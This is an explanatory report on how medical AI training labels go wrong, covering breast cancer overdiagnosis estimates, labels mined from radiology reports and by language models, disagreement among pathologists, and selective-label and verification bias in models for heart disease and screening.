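The ten-lesion example assumes that 60% of cancers are harmless. If the true figure for breast screening were 2%, "cancer" would be a good label for most purposes. Wang and colleagues report that published estimates range from about 10% to more than 50%, though some are lower.

Most of the dispute is about how to allow for lead time. When a screening programme starts, diagnoses rise because doctors find cancers early. Diagnoses should later fall below the usual level because those cancers have already been found. Only the excess that remains after this dip is overdiagnosis. Researchers who stop counting too soon will mistake lead time for overdiagnosis. The excess is also harder to measure if women in the comparison group are later screened.

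In September 2026 the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* published a review by Sisse Helle Njor and colleagues of all eight randomised trials of mammography. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Reassess a Major Risk of Breast Cancer Screening*, the team used Danish data as a reference because some regions of Denmark began screening 17 years before others. It compared diagnosis rates in the trials with Danish rates at the same points in time, accounting for the number of screening rounds and any screening in the control groups. The excess in the trials closely matched what would be expected in the Danish population, where the researchers put overdiagnosis at less than 5%. They argue that earlier trial-based estimates of 30% to 50% used data that had not yet matured.

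The result depends on the Danish estimate being right. *Overdiagnosis in screening mammography in Denmark*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers (Njor, Olsen and colleagues), followed women for at least eight years after they left the programme and estimated overdiagnosis at 2.3% (confidence interval −3% to 8%). But another analysis of Danish screening, by Karsten Jørgensen, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues, attributed about one in three cancers in women offered screening to overdiagnosis (reported in Imaging Technology News, 2017). Matching the trials to Denmark cannot settle which estimate is correct.

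In a separate study, *Long-term effectiveness and overdiagnosis in the NHS breast screening programme*, Dibden, Parmar and colleagues (2026) followed 2.5 million women in England and Wales for up to 33 years. Women who attended screening had 4% more breast cancer diagnoses than they would have had without it, and invitation to screening reduced deaths from breast cancer by 28%. The 4% figure depends heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, women who attended had 48% more diagnoses per year than uninvited women, mainly because the researchers observed the invited women at older ages and in later years, when breast cancer was more common. Adjusting for age and time removed the excess. Correcting also for differences between women who accept an invitation and women who don't produced the 4% figure, or 2% under a different assumption about attendance. One of the researchers, Robert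 Smith, also worked on the September review, so the two studies are not wholly independent.

Critics of the low estimates put more trust in randomised comparisons. Before the 2026 studies, Alexandra Barratt, Jørgensen and two colleagues responded to *Estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening* by defending an independent UK panel that had based its estimate on randomised trials with long follow-up. The title of their response includes the phrase "complexity is not a substitute for quality". Dibden and colleagues, however, cite a finding that studies of whole populations tend to exaggerate overdiagnosis compared with those that track each woman's screening history.

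Some of the disagreement comes from using different denominators. In the earlier example, screening added five diagnoses to an expected 20. Those five are an excess of 25% over the expected number, but 20% of all 25 diagnoses. If screening itself found 15 of the cancers, they are 33% of those. Dibden and colleagues' 4% is an excess over all diagnoses, including many from the years after a woman's last screen, so the share among screen-detected cancers would be higher. News reports often don't make this distinction clear. HealthDay (2026) describes the September result as under 5% of cancers found by screening in one place and under 5% of screenings in another.

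The long follow-up makes trial-based overdiagnosis estimates near 50% hard to defend for breast cancer as a whole, but overdiagnosis differs greatly between types. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and it does not always become invasive. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* (Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of DCIS overdiagnosis from 20% to 91%. A German simulation, *Age Limits of Breast Cancer Screening with Mammography*, estimated overdiagnosis at 49% to 57% for invasive cancer and DCIS together, with DCIS making up most of the overdiagnosed cases. It treats this as its most uncertain result.

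Even a firm figure would apply only to mammography as radiologists practised it in those trials and programmes. A model that detects subtler lesions would find a different mix of cancers, and a larger share of them could be harmless.

### Training on something closer to harm

Badal, Lee and Esserman (2023), in *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare*, recall that breast screening programmes used to measure success by the number of stage 0 tumours they found, including DCIS. They stopped when it became clear that many such tumours never progressed and that finding more of them had not brought a matching fall in invasive cancers. Researchers now also look at late-stage cancers, interval cancers and deaths. Oren, Gersh and Bhatt (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, call for a similar move towards clinically meaningful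 endpoints in imaging AI.

Developers could train on such outcomes directly, at a price:

| Target | Wait for the label | Supply of positive labels | Effect of treatment on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive or high-grade cancer | Until the biopsy result | Somewhat fewer than for any cancer | Little, as the biopsy usually comes first |
| Clinically significant prostate cancer | Until the biopsy or surgery result | Fewer than for any prostate cancer | Little, but detailed labels may require surgery |
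| Interval cancer | Until the next scheduled screen | A few per 1,000 screens | Removing a lesion stops it from becoming an interval cancer |
| Death from the cancer | Often decades | About a quarter as many as for diagnosis | Large, as a cured patient has the label 0 |

**Invasive or high-grade cancer.** This is the easiest change to make, because pathologists already record invasiveness and grade. Badal and colleagues criticise breast cancer risk models that combine DCIS with invasive disease, and recommend predicting each subtype separately. Suppose screening finds 80 invasive cancers, 5% of them overdiagnosed, and 20 cases of DCIS, 40% overdiagnosed. Training on "any cancer" rewards a model for finding 12 harmless lesions, while training on "invasive cancer" reduces that to four. But it also stops rewarding the model for finding the 12 cases of DCIS that would have mattered. Predicting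 the subtypes separately keeps those cases in the target, but the labels still describe how a lesion looks rather than whether it would have caused harm.

The label for clinically significant prostate cancer depends mainly on the tumour's grade, since low-grade prostate cancers often never cause harm. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* compares versions of one neural network, SPCNet, trained on MRI scans with different labels. Versions trained on radiologists' outlines missed some cancers that the others found and underestimated the extent of some tumours. In one typical patient, whose lesion contained both aggressive and indolent cancer, only the version trained on pixel-by-pixel pathology labels distinguished the two. The others marked the whole lesion as aggressive. These comparisons come from individual patients' scans, so they illustrate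 the benefit of detailed labels but don't measure it. Labels this detailed generally require a prostate that a surgeon has removed, so the training data over-represents men whose doctors thought surgery worthwhile.

**Interval cancer.** Cancers that cause symptoms between two screens are clearly capable of harm, and length bias helps developers here because fast-growing tumours are the most likely to appear in that gap. But interval cancers are rare. Wang and colleagues give a rate of about five per 1,000 screens for women with extremely dense breasts, so collecting 1,000 examples would take about 200,000 screens even in that group. Adding MRI to mammography roughly halved the rate, so the label depends on what other tests the programme offers. It also depends on the radiologists, because an aggressive cancer that they catch at the first screen never becomes an interval cancer. A model trained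 on this target alone would therefore learn partly what radiologists overlook and would not be rewarded for detecting the dangerous tumours they find.

Death from the disease is the training target closest to the clinical goal and the hardest to use. Dibden and colleagues recorded 187,503 breast cancer diagnoses and 46,657 deaths from the disease. At the rates they found among women invited to screening, recording 1,000 diagnoses would take about 310,000 woman-years of follow-up, and recording 1,000 deaths about 1.45 million. By the time enough deaths have accumulated, the scans may come from machines that hospitals no longer use.

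Treatment is a bigger problem for this label than the wait. If doctors find and treat all ten lesions and cure three of the four progressive ones, one woman dies and has the label 1. The three women whom treatment cured have the label 0, as do the six whose cancers were harmless. A model trained on these labels would learn to recognise the cancer that treatment could not cure and to ignore the three where detection saved a life. The pneumonia model made the same kind of mistake when it ranked asthmatics as low-risk because intensive care had kept them alive.

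Deaths are much more useful for comparing groups, because a randomised trial can count them without knowing which patients treatment saved. Jatoi and Pinsky note in *Breast Cancer Screening Trials* (2020) that the nine randomised trials of mammography that began between 1963 and 1990 took death from breast cancer as their main outcome. Most of the newer screening trials, of 3D mammography, MRI and ultrasound, have measured how many cancers the test detects.

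## Getting labels from reports, codes and expert readings

A team that has settled on a target still needs a label for every patient in its training data. Paying specialists to examine 100,000 X-rays is too expensive for most teams, so they usually take labels from records that someone made for another purpose. If the target is pneumonia, the possible sources each record something different:

| Source | What it records | How it could mislead |
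|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | The conditions a hospital claimed payment for | A mild pneumonia that did not affect the bill may have no code |
| Radiology reports | What the radiologist thought worth telling the referring doctor | "No change since yesterday" leaves out the pneumonia that was there yesterday |
| Panel readings | What experts see in the image | The experts may not know that the patient has a fever |
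| Pathology | What a pathologist sees in a tissue sample | Few pneumonia patients have a sample taken |
| Later outcomes | What happened to the patient under the care they received | A patient who recovers on antibiotics may look like one who was never ill |

The developers of the largest public chest X-ray datasets chose radiology reports, which hospitals already had in huge numbers.

### Mining reports with rules

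*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team at the US National Institutes of Health labelled about 109,000 chest X-rays. The team later expanded the dataset into ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 images and 14 findings. Software searched each X-ray's report for disease names, then analysed the grammar of each sentence to discard findings the radiologist had ruled out or was unsure about. In the phrase "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", for example, a simple text search might mark only the first condition as absent.

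The team tested the method on 2,435 reports from another collection, already annotated by people. About 90% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it identified 91% of the annotated findings. But the test measured agreement with the reports, and nobody checked the labels against the images. In one of the paper's own examples, the report describes lungs "without infiltrate or effusion", but the labels wrongly include infiltration.

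In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) labelled 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital using a program that classified every mention of a finding in the reports as positive, negative or uncertain. A finding was labelled positive if any mention was positive, uncertain if no mention was positive but at least one was uncertain, and negative if every mention was negative. If the report did not mention the finding, the label stayed blank. The program checked for "cannot exclude" before it checked for negations, because a rule that treats "exclude" as a negation would take "cannot exclude pneumothorax" to mean that the patient does not have a collapsed lung.

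Uncertain labels were common, and for pneumonia they outnumbered positive ones by 15,658 to 4,576. Irvin and colleagues tried five ways of training on them: ignoring them, counting them as 0, counting them as 1, replacing them with an earlier model's predictions, and treating them as a third class. They compared the results with the majority vote of three radiologists on 200 X-ray studies. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses, counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUROC of 0.858, and counting them as negative gave 0.811. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces, counting them as negative did better (0.932 against 0.899), although that difference could be due to chance. Radiologists often wrote that an image might show "atelectasis versus consolidation", and in many such cases the panel decided that it was atelectasis, so an uncertain label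 made atelectasis likely and consolidation unlikely.

### Audits by radiologists

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) checked the ChestX-ray14 labels against the images. He looked at 50 X-rays for each label and accepted any label that the image could plausibly support. He found that 70% of the labels for an enlarged heart and 74% of those for fluid around the lungs were correct, compared with 100% and 93% in the original test against reports. He was a single reader working with reduced-quality images, so some of the errors may be his.

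Other errors are harder to attribute to the reader. Of the X-rays labelled "emphysema", 86% showed air trapped under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema) rather than the lung disease. Of those labelled "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), 80% showed a chest drain, so doctors had already treated the condition, and often no other sign of it remained.

Oakden-Rayner argues that even perfect text mining would produce poor labels, because radiologists leave out findings that are already known or that don't matter to the referring doctor. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found more fault with the text mining itself. They asked two radiologists to review 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset labelled with the same program. Each radiologist agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels in each dataset. At least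 one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 CheXpert images, and in 64 of those cases the original report supported the radiologist, which suggests the program had misread the report.

These percentages are not error rates for the whole datasets, because the sample contained equal numbers of six labels, some of them rare. Agreement was lowest for "lung cancer", at 15% to 40%. CheXpert's 14 labels include "lung lesion" but not lung cancer, so renaming the label for the audit may have caused some of that disagreement. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on roughly one label in five.

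### Random and systematic errors

How much harm wrong labels do depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient or the image, such as typing mistakes. If a patient's true probability of disease is *p*, the probability that the label is 1 becomes

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

A model trained on these labels will learn to give a patient with a true risk of 90% a score of 82%, and a patient with a true risk of 10% a score of 18%. The scores move towards the middle, but the patients stay in the same order, so the model can rank them as well as one trained on perfect labels if it has enough additional examples. Its probabilities will still need correcting. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Label Error Detection* that large networks can also memorise individual wrong labels.

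The emphysema errors follow a pattern visible in the image, so a model can reduce its loss by learning to recognise air under the skin. Training on more X-rays labelled the same way will only make it better at that. If radiologists tend not to mention small amounts of fluid around the lungs, a model trained on their reports will likewise learn to ignore small amounts. Both errors will count as correct if the test labels come from the same source.

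### Reading reports with language models

Language models can read reports without hand-written rules. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (Kooklan, 2026) analyses one entry to a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) contest to detect 12 findings on knee MRI scans. The training data contained 4,407 scans with reports in at least nine languages. Two specialist radiologists and an adjudicator had labelled only 58 of the scans.

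Kooklan used a public set of labels made by a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which read every report and estimated the probability of each finding. Measured against the experts' labels for 58 scans, these labels had an average AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.776 for the rule-based reader in Kooklan's first entry. This compares only one program of each kind, but it suggests that language models avoid many of the reading errors that the older methods made.

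Labels taken from reports can't capture what the radiologist did not write. Only 14% of the reports mentioned synovitis, an inflammation of the joint lining, as present or absent. Reports can also contradict expert readings. In 13 of the 35 knees where the experts saw excess fluid (effusion), the report stated that there was none, probably because the reporting radiologists required more fluid before reporting it.

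Kooklan also used a public image model that had learned from the same report labels, and averaged its predictions with those labels half and half. The table gives the agreement of each with the experts:

| Finding | Report labels | Image model | Half-and-half blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tear of the anterior cruciate ligament | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Osteoarthritis behind the kneecap | 0.945 | 0.809 | 0.915 |
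| Effusion | 0.820 | 0.957 | 0.928 |
| Synovitis | 0.783 | 0.840 | 0.857 |
| Average of all 12 findings | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.927 |

The reports were better for ligament tears, which radiologists nearly always mention, and the image model was better for effusion. The blend of the two scored 0.035 higher on average than the report labels (95% interval 0.019 to 0.052).

Eight of the top ten teams published their methods, and seven of those gave language models the scans as well as the reports. The second-placed team reported that its labels' agreement with the experts rose from 0.899 to 0.942. However, all eight teams compared versions of their labels on the same 58 scans, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

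### Why closer labels did not produce a better model

Kooklan then trained one network on the report labels alone and another of the same kind on the blend. On the contest's hidden test, the first scored 0.877 and the second 0.872. The blend no longer had an advantage, but the difference is too small to show that the report labels were better, especially as Kooklan trained each network only once and with slightly different code.

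The agreement figures describe the answers used in training, and some of those answers came from a report that the trained network never sees. The network's accuracy depends on what it can learn from the images. As the first section of this report showed, the best score for an image is the average label among images like it. With the blended labels, that is

best score = ½ × average report label + ½ × image model's prediction

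The image model had learned to predict the average report label for a given image. If its predictions were perfect, the two halves of the blend would be equal on average, and a network trained on the blend would have the same target scores as one trained on the reports. Blending corrects some individual labels by averaging out errors unrelated to the image, but training on thousands of scans does that anyway. A blend may still be useful in other projects, because real image models are imperfect and smoother labels can help when data are scarce.

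In an earlier check on the 58 scans, the network trained on the blend had scored higher, 0.876 to 0.857. That comparison may have been unfair, because the image model could have learned from the reports of the scans held back for testing and passed some of that information to the network through the blended labels.

### Disagreement among pathologists

Expert labels are uncertain too, even when they are based on tissue. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* describes a melanoma unit where two specialists re-examined 121 pigmented skin lesions that other pathologists had already diagnosed. The diagnoses differed in 68 cases (56%), and the specialists changed five from benign to melanoma. Agreement on melanoma had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lesions sent to a specialist unit are probably harder to diagnose than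 average, and the specialists worked with a team that had examined the patients.

Specialists agree better with one another. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* cites a test in which 16 specialists diagnosed 48 lesions. Kappa was about 0.7 when the diagnoses were grouped into five classes and near misses received partial credit. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* notes that pathologists are most consistent about clearly benign and clearly malignant lesions. The labels are therefore least reliable for borderline lesions, where a doctor would most want help from a model.

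This also limits the more detailed cancer labels from the previous section. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* summarises research on how consistently pathologists grade DCIS. Kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.78 depending on the study and the feature graded, and most values were below 0.60.

### Remedies and their limits

Using several readers reduces random error. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. In CheXpert's final test, the model did better than each of three radiologists on three of the five findings, but not than their majority vote. Voting does not help if the readers share a habit, such as ignoring small amounts of fluid.

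Adjudication, in which another expert settles disagreements, produces one label per case, but that label doesn't show how close the decision was. The RSNA released only the final labels for its 58 scans, so outside researchers can't tell whether the blend's score of 0.927 is worse than a second expert's would be.

Soft labels preserve disagreement between readers. If three of five readers see pneumonia, the label can be 0.6 instead of 1. Cross-entropy works with fractional labels, so the model learns to predict the share of readers who would see the disease. It still learns any bias that the readers have in common.

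Software can also search for labels that look wrong. Chaudhry and colleagues train a network on the existing labels, then use the numbers it computes just before its final score to estimate what is typical of each class. They flag any image that fits the other class much better than its own. In one example, correcting the labels and retraining cut errors on the test set by 33.8%. This kind of method is suited to isolated mistakes. Their estimate of what is typical is reliable only if no more than half of a class is unusual. In ChestX-ray14's emphysema class, where few labels are correct, the method could easily flag the correct ones.

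Oakden-Rayner recommends having experts label a separate test set by looking at the images, which can reveal systematic errors even if the training labels are unchanged. In Kooklan's analysis, for example, adjusting each score for how often reports from that type of scanner mentioned the finding raised agreement with the reports by 0.003 but made no consistent difference to agreement with the experts. A developer who could check only against the reports would have kept the adjustment, even though it mostly captured local writing habits.

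Expert test sets are usually small, however. Each finding was present in only 9 to 35 of the 58 knees, so the AUROC for a single finding has a standard error of about 0.04 to 0.08. A set this size can expose a badly mislabelled finding but is too small to choose between two similar models. A panel that sees only the images also cannot label what the images don't show, such as whether an early cancer would ever have caused harm.

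## Accounting for who was tested

Labels that exist only for patients whom someone decided to test are called selective labels. An expert panel can relabel an existing X-ray, but it can't supply the result of a biopsy that nobody performed. Developers can count the untested patients as healthy or leave them out of the data, but either choice can bias the model.

### Counting untested patients as healthy

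Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that developers of models for sepsis and hospital-acquired infections often label untested patients 0. The reason is practical, because a model trained only on tested patients may not apply to anyone else. But a label of 1 then requires both a test and a positive result, so the model learns

score(x) ≈ P(tested | x) × P(disease | x, tested)

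Suppose that 20% of the patients in each of two groups have a disease, and that doctors test 80% of group A and 40% of group B, regardless of who is ill. If the inputs reveal the group, the model will estimate the risk at 16% for group A and 8% for group B. A hospital that uses these scores to decide whom to test will find still fewer of the cases in group B, and a model retrained on the new records will rate that group's risk even lower.

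Chang and colleagues call a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship". They reserve "undertesting" for a difference between patients at the same risk, since a group with less disease may reasonably have fewer tests. In their simulations, the gap between groups in how accurately a model ranked patients (AUROC) grew when doctors undertested the higher-risk group and missed cases as a result. When doctors undertested the lower-risk group, the gap was at most 0.01, because that group had fewer cases to miss. Chang and colleagues also prove that no gap arises if the two groups have the same inputs and the same relation between inputs and disease. Even then, the model's predicted risks could be too low for both groups.

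The researchers then looked at MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of records from a Boston hospital, with 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to have several common tests, including chest X-rays and blood cultures. Some definitions of sepsis include a blood culture order, so a difference in ordering can directly change which patients are labeled as having sepsis. The comparisons did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so they show disparate censorship but do not show that Black patients were tested less than their condition warranted.

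### Leaving untested patients out

Developers who keep only the patients who had the reference standard risk verification bias. This is an error in measured accuracy that arises when which patients get the reference standard depends on the result of the test under study or on a doctor's judgement. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of PSA testing for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information on how many cancers the test misses.

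Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 sick people and 90 of 900 healthy ones, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors biopsy everyone it flags and a random 10% of the others, which adds two sick people and 81 healthy ones. Among people with a biopsy, the model's sensitivity appears to be 98% (80 of 82) and its specificity 47% (81 of 171). *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same pattern, in which leaving out unverified patients exaggerates sensitivity and understates specificity.

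Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised a correction that, in this example, gives each unflagged person who had a biopsy a weight of ten. This restores the 20 missed cases and the 810 healthy people whom the model correctly did not flag. However, the estimate of 20 missed cases rests on only two people. If the biopsies of unflagged people had by chance included four sick people, the corrected sensitivity would have been 67%.

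A related error, differential verification bias, can arise when some patients get a different reference standard from others. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive test, an X-ray of the lung arteries with injected dye. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether evidence of an embolism appeared later.

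Verification bias was common long before machine learning. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. It remains common in studies of AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* calls it the main limitation of the 13 studies it reviews. Only seven of them checked a cancer registry for cancers among women whose screens were clear. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing* found a similar problem with thyroid nodules, because generally only those removed by surgeons had a confirmed diagnosis. It concludes that models trained and tested on patients who had surgery probably look better than they would in practice.

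### Disease that the model cannot see

Leaving out untested patients can also reverse a model's ranking. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) explain how this could happen with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, which involves passing a thin tube into the coronary arteries and injecting dye. Because the procedure is invasive, they use it only when they suspect a blockage.

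Some forms of the syndrome produce clear changes on an ECG, but others, such as unstable angina, can occur with a normal one. Schubert and colleagues therefore divide the target into a visible part, whose probability depends on the ECG *x*, and a hidden part, which affects the same share of patients, π, whatever their ECG looks like. A model given only the ECG can't detect the hidden part, though doctors can often suspect it from symptoms and blood tests.

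Let a(x) be the probability that a patient with ECG *x* and hidden disease gets tested, and b(x) the probability for a patient with the same ECG but no hidden disease. Bayes' rule gives the odds of hidden disease, meaning the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it:

odds if tested = π/(1 − π) × a(x)/b(x)

odds if untested = π/(1 − π) × (1 − a(x))/(1 − b(x))

Suppose that 10% of patients have hidden disease, whether their ECG looks normal or abnormal. Doctors test 90% of the patients with hidden disease, whatever the ECG shows. Among patients without it, they test 80% of those with an abnormal ECG but only 10% of those with a normal-looking one. Among tested patients with a normal-looking ECG, the odds of hidden disease are 0.1/0.9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or a probability of 50%. Among those with an abnormal ECG, the odds are 0.1/0.9 × 0.9/0.8 = 1/8, or a probability of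 11%.

Suppose also that, among patients without hidden disease, the visible disease affects 5% of those with a normal-looking ECG and 35% of those with an abnormal one.

| | Normal-looking ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden disease, tested patients | 50% | 11% |
| Hidden disease, untested patients | 1% | 5% |
| Either disease, tested patients | 53% | 42% |
| Either disease, untested patients | 6% | 38% |

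Doctors have little reason to test a patient whose ECG looks normal, so when they do, it is often because something else worries them. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG is therefore a sign of higher risk. A model that learns this pattern perfectly will rank untested patients in the wrong order.

The reversal requires both hidden disease and selective testing. If doctors tested at random, 10% of tested patients would have hidden disease whether their ECG was normal or abnormal, and disease would still be more common overall among those with abnormal ECGs. In a simulation where hidden disease made up 70% of cases, Schubert and colleagues gradually shifted the testing policy from random to fully targeted. The AUROC among untested patients fell below 0.5 a little over halfway through the shift and reached 0.38 at the end.

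### ECG models in untested patients

Schubert and colleagues looked for this reversal in emergency department records from one urban teaching hospital. They fine-tuned three ECG foundation models on patients who had undergone catheterisation, labelling each patient by whether they then had a stent or bypass surgery to restore blood flow (revascularisation) within 10 days of the visit.

Because nobody knows which untested patients had a blockage, the researchers checked whether these patients' scores predicted major adverse cardiovascular events, such as damage to the heart muscle, a dangerous heart rhythm or death, over the next 30 days. The untested group had 65,854 visits and the catheterised group had 2,437.

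They also trained models on a dataset of ECGs from Chongqing, China. All 18,909 patients in the dataset had undergone catheterisation, and the labels distinguished forms of the syndrome. One label marked a complete or nearly complete blockage of an artery (occlusion). STEMI is a heart attack that produces a characteristic change on the ECG, and NSTEMI is one without that change. In unstable angina, the heart muscle is short of blood, but a blood test shows no sign that muscle cells have died.

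| Training target | AUROC for revascularisation, catheterised patients | AUROC for 30-day events, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation (three models) | 0.740 to 0.770 | 0.381 to 0.478 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.517 |
| Occlusion | 0.636 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.638 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.626 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.310 |

A developer with data only on catheterised patients would have chosen one of the three revascularisation models, all of which did worse than chance among untested patients. The models trained on occlusion, STEMI and NSTEMI looked weaker in the catheterised group but could still rank untested patients by risk. Among untested patients, the share with an event rose from 2.7% in the tenth with the lowest occlusion scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. For the unstable angina model, the share fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring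 tenth to 5.7% in the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome seems to have learned both patterns, since events were most common among patients with its lowest and highest scores.

These results fit the theory but don't isolate the mechanism. Cardiovascular events are an imperfect proxy for missed disease because some missed blockages cause no event within 30 days and many events have other causes. An event followed 12.7% of untested visits, which is probably far more than missed blockages could explain. The comparison changes both the patients and the outcome being predicted, so some of the drop in AUROC may come from the change in outcome. All the untested patients came from one hospital's emergency department.

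The unstable angina result may have a simpler explanation. Patients who had a heart attack instead of unstable angina were presumably labelled 0 in that model's training data, which would have taught it to give low scores to ECGs that show heart attacks. Its AUROC for 30-day events was already below chance (0.402) among catheterised patients, so applying the model to untested patients cannot explain the whole reversal.

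### Correction by weighting

A common remedy for selective labels is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested. The developer estimates each patient's probability of being tested, *e*, and multiplies each tested patient's contribution to the loss by (1 − e)/e. A tested patient who had a 10% chance of being tested gets a weight of 9, and one who had a 90% chance gets a weight of 1/9.

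In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, the AUROC among untested patients was 0.378 with or without weights based on the ECG signal alone, because such weights don't change the disease rate the model learns for a given ECG. In the worked example, everyone with a normal-looking ECG gets the same weight. Those ECGs then count for more in the data as a whole, but 53% of the tested patients who have them still have the disease after weighting.

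Suppose instead that the records include a symptom found in everyone with hidden disease and nobody else. Of 10,000 patients with a normal-looking ECG, doctors test 900 with the symptom and 900 without it. Each tested patient with the symptom gets a weight of one-ninth, so those 900 count as 100 people. Each tested patient without it gets a weight of nine, so those 900 count as 8,100. The weighted group matches the untested group exactly, including its 1% rate of hidden disease.

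In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, training the model with weights based on the true testing probabilities, including the clinical signal that doctors used, raised the AUROC to 0.638. Training on the visible disease alone, without weights, gave the same AUROC, but the predicted probabilities were less accurate because the label left out the hidden cases. The choice depends on whether a team has good records of why doctors ordered tests or labels that separate the forms of the disease.

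A hospital can also know the testing probabilities because it set them itself. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, studied models that predict the results of three laboratory tests using Stanford patient records. In their simulated deployment, an alert advises doctors against ordering a test when the model can predict its result confidently. The hospital then stops collecting results for the easy cases, and the model looks worse because it is evaluated on the harder ones that remain. Its AUROC appeared up to 20% lower than its true value, which might lead a hospital to abandon a model that worked.

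Corbin and colleagues propose randomly withholding some alerts. If the hospital withholds 5%, it counts each test ordered in those cases 20 times when calculating the AUROC. This recovered the true value in their simulations, although withholding fewer alerts made the estimate noisier. The method covers only tests that a doctor was about to order, so it can't reveal disease in patients nobody thought to test.

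The direction of the error depends on which labels are missing. Corbin and colleagues also simulated a model with a true AUROC of 0.84. Its measured AUROC was 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to have labels, and 0.91 when easy cases were. In another simulation, patients with the disease were twice as likely to have a label as those without it. The AUROC did not change, but the measured PPV was 0.86 when the true value was 0.75, and the model seemed to underestimate risk even though it was perfectly calibrated.

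### What happened to untested patients

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used later outcomes to judge doctors' decisions about testing for heart attack. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients later had a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers trained a model on 16,405 variables available at the start of the visit to predict which tests would lead to treatment.

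Many tests had little chance of helping. The researchers estimated that 62% cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved. But many patients the model rated as high-risk went untested. In the data held back from training, 266 tests had led to treatment. If the model was right, there would have been 2,738 more such tests had its high-risk untested patients been tested, which the researchers considered implausible. Doctors had probably seen reassuring signs that were missing from the model's data. When the researchers added ECGs for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

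Among the untested patients in the top tenth of predicted risk, 15.6% had an adverse cardiac event within the next 30 days. Guidelines recommend considering a test when the expected rate is 2%. This group made up 0.15% of untested patients, because the researchers had set the risk cut-offs using the tested patients.

High event rates don't prove that a test would have helped, since doctors may have judged some patients too frail for treatment. The researchers therefore removed everyone who had received an ECG, which doctors give to anyone they suspect of having a heart problem. The highest-risk patients who remained still had an event rate of 4.3%.

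The researchers also used a natural experiment. Some triage shifts tested more patients than others, and which shift a patient met depended largely on when they arrived. Across all patients, a higher testing rate had no statistically significant effect on health. But high-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least, a reduction of roughly a third. This supports the claim that doctors were missing patients whom testing would have helped, provided that the shifts differed only in how much they tested. The number of such patients is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number already tested.

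The model overestimated risk among untested patients, but untested patients with higher scores had more events. It may have avoided the reversal that Schubert and colleagues found because its inputs included the main symptom, past diagnoses and laboratory results, so it was missing less information about the disease. It was also trained on adverse events among untested patients.

### Options for developers

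A developer can start by asking clinicians why they order the test and comparing the answers with the model's inputs. If doctors act on symptoms that the model doesn't receive, the developer can add those symptoms or choose a target the model can detect from its existing inputs. Schubert and colleagues give the example of invasive lobular breast cancer, which can be invisible on a mammogram. A model that receives only mammograms might do better with a target limited to cancers that show up on them, although it would need a clear warning about the cancers it can't find.

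Disease rates from outside the dataset can also constrain a model's risk estimates for untested people. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, modelled breast cancer risk in 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with cancer. The researchers used national statistics to fix the average risk across all the women at 2%, which implies a risk of about 1% among those without a mammogram.

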